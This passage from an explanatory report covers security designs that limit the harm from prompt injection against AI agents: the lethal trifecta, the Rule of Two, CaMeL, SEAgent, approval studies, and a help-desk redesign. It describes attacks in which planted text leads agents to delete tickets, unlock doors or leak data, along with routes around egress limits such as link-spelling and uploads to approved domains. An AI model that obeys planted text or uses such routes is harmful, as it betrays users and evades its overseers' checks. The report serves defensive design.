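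This evidence does not measure how much harm planted text causes. A planted page does damage only if an agent reads it, the model follows it, and the harness allows the resulting action. Google counted pages, so a 32% rise in attempts could come with more harm, or with less if models improved faster than attackers. The Cline compromise shows that damage is possible, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it happens.

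Successful attacks may also go unrecorded. Users usually see only an agent's final answer, which may give no sign that anything went wrong, so the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed tested whether attacks could be concealed. An archive of public pages contains no private tickets, server logs or mailboxes, so a company that wants to know how often strangers plant text in these has to search its own. Most of its first matches will probably be harmless too.

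## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Even the best models and filters let some planted text through, so a company should design each agent as if an attacker will one day control it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", meaning the worst outcome it can produce before an independent decision is needed.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

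An agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, reads text that an attacker can write, and has a way to send information out. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The help desk's mail agent has all three abilities. It can see other customers' messages in the support mailbox, it reads strangers' emails, and it can send email to any address.

Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the text completely deceives the model. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, but finding every route can be hard. For example, a tool that only loads images can still leak data, because the agent can put the data in the image's web address.

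Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or a server setting. If a task needs all three properties, a person has to approve what the agent does, or the company needs another reliable check. Meta gives three examples of agents that meet the rule:

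| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the company restricts the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't visit web addresses it made up |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | Software filters the agent's data according to who wrote it |

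All four agents in the help desk's original design arguably have all three properties. The records agent, for instance, reads a billing remark that a customer wrote, has access to other customers' records and can edit them. Under Meta's rule, none of the four should run unattended.

### An agent that meets the rule and still does harm

Suppose the company adds an agent that removes duplicate tickets. It can read and delete tickets, but it can't access customer records or send anything outside the company. The company doesn't consider its tickets sensitive, so it judges that the agent has properties A and C but not B. A stranger then submits a ticket claiming that all the other open tickets are duplicates, and the agent deletes them. The help desk loses its backlog even though no data has left the company.

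Willison (2025) welcomed the Rule of Two in *New prompt injection papers* because it covers changes of state as well as theft. He soon noticed this gap, however, and objected on Hacker News (simonw, 2025) that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", although an agent with both can do harm without any private data. Meta has since revised the diagram.

The ticket system could count as a sensitive system under B, because losing its contents would do damage. One of Meta's examples supports this reading. In it, an email agent with properties A and C works in a test environment, where an attack would have no meaningful impact. But if B covers every system where a change could do damage, the company has to know which changes would do damage before it can apply the rule.

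The rule applies to a single session, so it can also miss attacks that span several. In the Cline attack, the triage job and the release job might each have passed the rule on its own, but the triage job could alter files that the release job later loaded. A company therefore has to treat anything an exposed agent has saved as untrusted input to the next session.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. This prevents data theft, but text from the web is still in the context. If the agent can edit the internal systems, planted text can still lead it to damage them.

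### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The Rule of Two removes an ability from the whole agent. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, instead controls which data can reach each tool call.

CaMeL builds on a design from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. The CaMeL researchers found a weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, but an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though every step was part of its plan.

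*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL deals with this. In its example, the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

1. The privileged model reads only this request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the email, gets the address from it and sends the reminder.
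2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only a value that has the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter keeps labels on each value that record where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the email, so it counts as untrusted too.
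5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. If the address is one the user already trusts, the message goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

This is a form of information-flow control, an older method in computer security that tracks where data came from and where it may go. Let $S(v)$ be the set of sources behind a value $v$, and $R(v)$ the set of people who may read it. If a program computes $v$ from $v_1$ and $v_2$, the usual rule is

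$$S(v) = S(v_1) \cup S(v_2), \qquad R(v) = R(v_1) \cap R(v_2)$$

The combined value keeps all the sources of its parts, but only people allowed to read both parts may read it. If a program combines the florist's balance with the bakery's ticket, both customers are sources of the result, and only staff may read it. A policy can list the trusted sources $T$ for a particular tool call. The call goes ahead only if $S(v) \subseteq T$ and every recipient is in $R(v)$.

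### What CaMeL guarantees and what gets past it

Planted text can't add a step to CaMeL's plan, because the model that writes the plan never sees it. The interpreter also blocks any value whose labels break the policy for a tool call. Both guarantees hold even if the text completely deceives the quarantined model. They depend on correct labels and policies, and on the user's request containing no text from a stranger.

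Tests on a related design show why the planner must not read outside text. In IsolateGPT, a central model writes the plan and separate models each handle one tool. Ji and colleagues planted instructions in a retrieval database. The attack succeeded in 43% to 55% of cases when the central model read the planted text, but in only 3% to 6% when one of the separate models did.

CaMeL can still accept a false value inside a permitted plan. A policy that accepted IDs only from trusted sources would have stopped the attack on the homeowner described earlier, but it would also have blocked his legitimate request, because his daughter's real ID came in a message too.

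CaMeL also does not block a false summary, because showing an engineer the answer to a question breaks no policy, even if the answer repeats a planted explanation.

According to Willison, CaMeL's developers acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve prompt injection. They point out that users have to write and maintain the policies and handle approval requests.

Some tasks don't fit the design. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to do whatever the emails from a certain address request. The privileged model can't plan this because the steps are in emails it isn't allowed to read. The help-desk clerk's standing task of getting each new ticket resolved has the same problem. A partial solution is to prepare a plan for each type of ticket and have the quarantined model choose the type from a fixed list. A stranger can then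 influence which plan runs but can't add a new one.

Restrictions of this kind can make an agent much less useful. Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT on API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tasks that require tools. On tasks with two tools, 79.3% of an unprotected agent's tool calls were correct, compared with 37.3% for IsolateGPT, which also wrongly flagged 18.3% of the harmless tasks as attacks and took about three times as long. These figures are only a rough guide to CaMeL, and they come from researchers presenting a competing system.

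In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Willison discusses a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that describes designs for constraining agents so that they cannot solve arbitrary tasks. The researchers consider the added security worth this limitation. For example, if an agent can only choose among ten prepared jobs, no planted text can make it do an eleventh, but it also can't help a customer who needs one. Willison points out that whoever builds the agent has to implement these designs, so they don't help a user who connects MCP tools from several different sources.

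### Labels and rules between agents

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues proposed in January 2026, applies similar tracking to systems with several agents. It uses mandatory access control, in which a program outside the agents enforces the rules and no agent can grant itself an exception. The program relies on fixed labels:

| What has labels | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| Tool | Acts on local, external or physical things; reads, writes or executes; low, moderate or high sensitivity; output trusted or unfiltered; output general or personal |
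| Agent | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Retrieval database | Trusted or unfiltered; general or personal |

As a task proceeds, SEAgent draws a graph of which agents, tools and databases have passed information to each other. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for forbidden paths. Ji and colleagues tested four rules:

1. Unfiltered output from an external tool may not lead to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity.
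2. Highly sensitive personal data may not lead to the tool that sends email.
3. Content from an unfiltered database may not lead to a tool above low sensitivity.
4. A message from an unfiltered agent may not lead to a tool above low sensitivity.

Each rule also covers paths that run through other agents. In the smart-lock attack, the search agent counted as unfiltered, so SEAgent blocked the path from it through the lock agent to the tool that unlocks the door. If the search agent had been honest but had read planted text on a web page, the first rule should have caught the same attack.

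The first two rules follow two classic models of information flow. The Biba model keeps untrustworthy information from affecting trusted operations, and the Bell-LaPadula model keeps secrets from people who lack clearance. The trifecta addresses the same two concerns more roughly, since it applies to a whole agent instead of to each path.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on two benchmarks. InjecAgent, like AgentDojo, plants instructions in an agent's data.

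| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, text in tool results | 7% to 46%, by category | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, text in a database | 50% to 80%, by category | 43% to 55% through the planner, 3% to 6% through the other models | 0% |

The zeros follow almost directly from the rules. If the labels are right, SEAgent blocks every sensitive action that follows an unfiltered external result, whatever the result contains. This makes it a stronger defence than a filter, because an attacker can't get past it by rewording the text. But SEAgent would also block the bakery owner's change of address, since a ticket is unfiltered external text and editing a customer record is a sensitive write.

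Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on other benchmarks, so their tests don't show how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the rules would block. On API-Bank, SEAgent raised only two false alarms. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but this is poor advice because anyone can edit it.

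When SEAgent also used its memory component, which decides what an agent keeps from earlier exchanges, average correctness on API-Bank was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call this difference modest, but on tasks with two tools, correctness dropped from 74.4% to 50.0%.

The researchers didn't apply any labels or rules in their test with several agents, so it doesn't show how much legitimate cooperation between agents the rules would prevent. In this test, SEAgent achieved slightly more of the goals in travel planning and clearly more in mortgage applications, and it used about a third fewer tokens. The test also showed that checking the rules is fast, at 3 to 6 milliseconds on average.

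SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids, so a mistaken label can let an attack through unnoticed. When a rule requires SEAgent to ask the user, the user can choose to allow the same pattern permanently, which would also let through a later attack that uses that pattern. SEAgent also labels each tool and database as a whole, which is too coarse for the help desk's customer records.

### Limits in shipped products

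Several companies have restricted how their agents can send data out. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to many ChatGPT users in June 2026. It limits outbound network requests with fixed rules that planted text can't change. It doesn't keep planted text out of the conversation, so an answer can still be wrong. OpenAI's head of security says the mode reduces functionality and is meant for people at higher risk. Willison reasonably infers that ChatGPT's default settings offer weaker protection against data theft.

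Small gaps can defeat such a limit. Claude's chat could open a web address only if the user had typed it, its search tool had returned it, or a page it had already opened linked to it. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and got Claude to spell out a user's name, home city and employer by choosing links in order. Anthropic closed the gap in July by stopping Claude from following links on pages it had opened.

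An agent limited to approved destinations can still send data to an attacker. Anthropic's Cowork agent could connect only to approved domains, but these included Anthropic's file storage service. The security company PromptArmor showed that planted text could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but the emails could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could send data to an attacker. A company that restricts where an agent sends email therefore also has to restrict what the email contains.

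### How often people catch a dangerous action

Meta's rule, CaMeL and SEAgent can all refer a decision to a person when software can't make it. To measure how well this works, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, published in August 2026, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

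Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply this overlap:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, but they caught six. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

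Anthropic had an interest in this result because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had nothing to lose in the test environment, so an engineer responsible for live servers might be more careful. But the commands were openly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than most real attacks.

If an attack deceives an agent with probability $a$, and a reviewer catches the resulting action with probability $c$, the chance that the attack gets through is

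$$a(1-c)$$

With $c = 0.136$, approval stops only about one in seven of the attacks that reach it. A company can improve this by asking for approval less often. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. The difference suggests that people read some requests more closely than others, though they may just dislike many of the plans.

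The person also has to see the right information. For an email, this includes the recipient, the full message and the source of the address. For a command, it includes the exact text and the records that led to it. SEAgent's prompts show the path the information took and a brief explanation of the risk. The agent's summary is not enough, because the attacker may have influenced it.

A plausible false diagnosis can pass even a careful review. In the earlier example, a planted explanation leads the operations agent to restore an old version of the web server. The command is normal, and nothing in it or the agent's report shows that an outsider caused the errors.

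The engineer needs evidence that doesn't come through the agent. An ordinary program could count how many accounts the failed requests came from and warn that the old version has a known security hole. Anthropic's study didn't include cases like this, and fewer people might catch them than the 13.6% who refused an openly dangerous command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which makes sense if such changes are rare and the reviewer has enough information.

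### Redesigning the help desk

Text from outsiders reaches the help desk's agents in four places: tickets, the fields customers fill in on their own records, incoming email and the server log. It could lead to four kinds of harm: a false case note, a change to another customer's record, a harmful email to someone outside, and a harmful command on a live server. Pairing each place with each harm gives 16 possible paths. A path is open if the agents can cause the harm before anyone makes an independent decision.

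All 16 paths are open in the original design. The triage agent can pass tasks to the other three agents and reads the reports they send back, so text from any of the four places can reach any agent.

The first change separates the agents. Instead of writing tasks for the others, the triage agent now chooses a job from a fixed list, such as changing an address or checking failed exports. An ordinary program starts the job and reports only whether it worked. To change an address, the program takes the account number from sign-in and the new address from its own field on the web form, then updates the record without using a model. Even a triage agent that has read a false case note can't change either value. Text from each place now reaches only the agent that reads it directly, which leaves four open paths.

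The second change is to narrow the agents' permissions. The records agent gets a narrow token, of the kind Dantuluri and Sundi recommend, for only the account that the employee has open. A hostile billing remark can then affect only the record of the customer who wrote it. The operations agent can clear the temporary disk, restart the export service or run a test export, but it must propose any other repair to the engineer. Three paths remain open, including the one from the log to the servers. A stranger could still cause a restart at a bad time, but the possible damage is much smaller.

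The third change is to require approval for outside mail. The mail agent can send a few fixed messages, without images, to the address on file. A clerk has to approve anything else. This leaves two open paths:

| Where the text enters | False case note | Another customer's record | Harmful outside email | Harmful server command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Customer's own fields | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
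| Incoming email | Closed | Closed | Needs a clerk's approval | Closed |
| Server log | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open for three repairs; others need an engineer's approval |

Approval is practical here only because the fixed messages don't need it. Suppose the help desk answers 10,000 tickets a month. A clerk who had to approve every reply would get nearly 500 requests each working day. If only 2% of replies need something other than a fixed message, the clerk gets about ten requests a day and has time to read them.

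The count of open paths leaves out some of the danger. Both kinds of approval can fail, and each agent can still mislead the employee who reads its report. OpenAI also points out that approving a message doesn't undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive data, which might leak through another permitted route. The mail agent should therefore see only the conversation it is answering, not the whole support mailbox. For the false case note, the company can use the source labels and review described in the section on memory.

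The bakery owner would still get everything she asked for. The program changes her address, the operations agent clears the disk, and the mail agent sends her a fixed message. Other useful tasks are lost or need a person:

- A customer reports that exports fail only when a company name contains an apostrophe. The triage agent can't pass this detail on, so an engineer has to read the ticket.
- The records agent can no longer find and merge duplicate accounts, because it sees only one account at a time.
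- A customer wants a copy of an invoice sent to a new accountant. The email waits until a clerk has approved it.
- A new kind of fault appears at night. Exports stay down until the on-call engineer has approved a repair.

The company can estimate these losses in advance by running last month's tickets through the new design and counting how many need a person. If too many do, it will be tempted to make exceptions. For example, letting the triage agent forward customers' fault descriptions to the operations agent would solve the apostrophe problem but also reopen the path from a stranger's ticket to the live servers.
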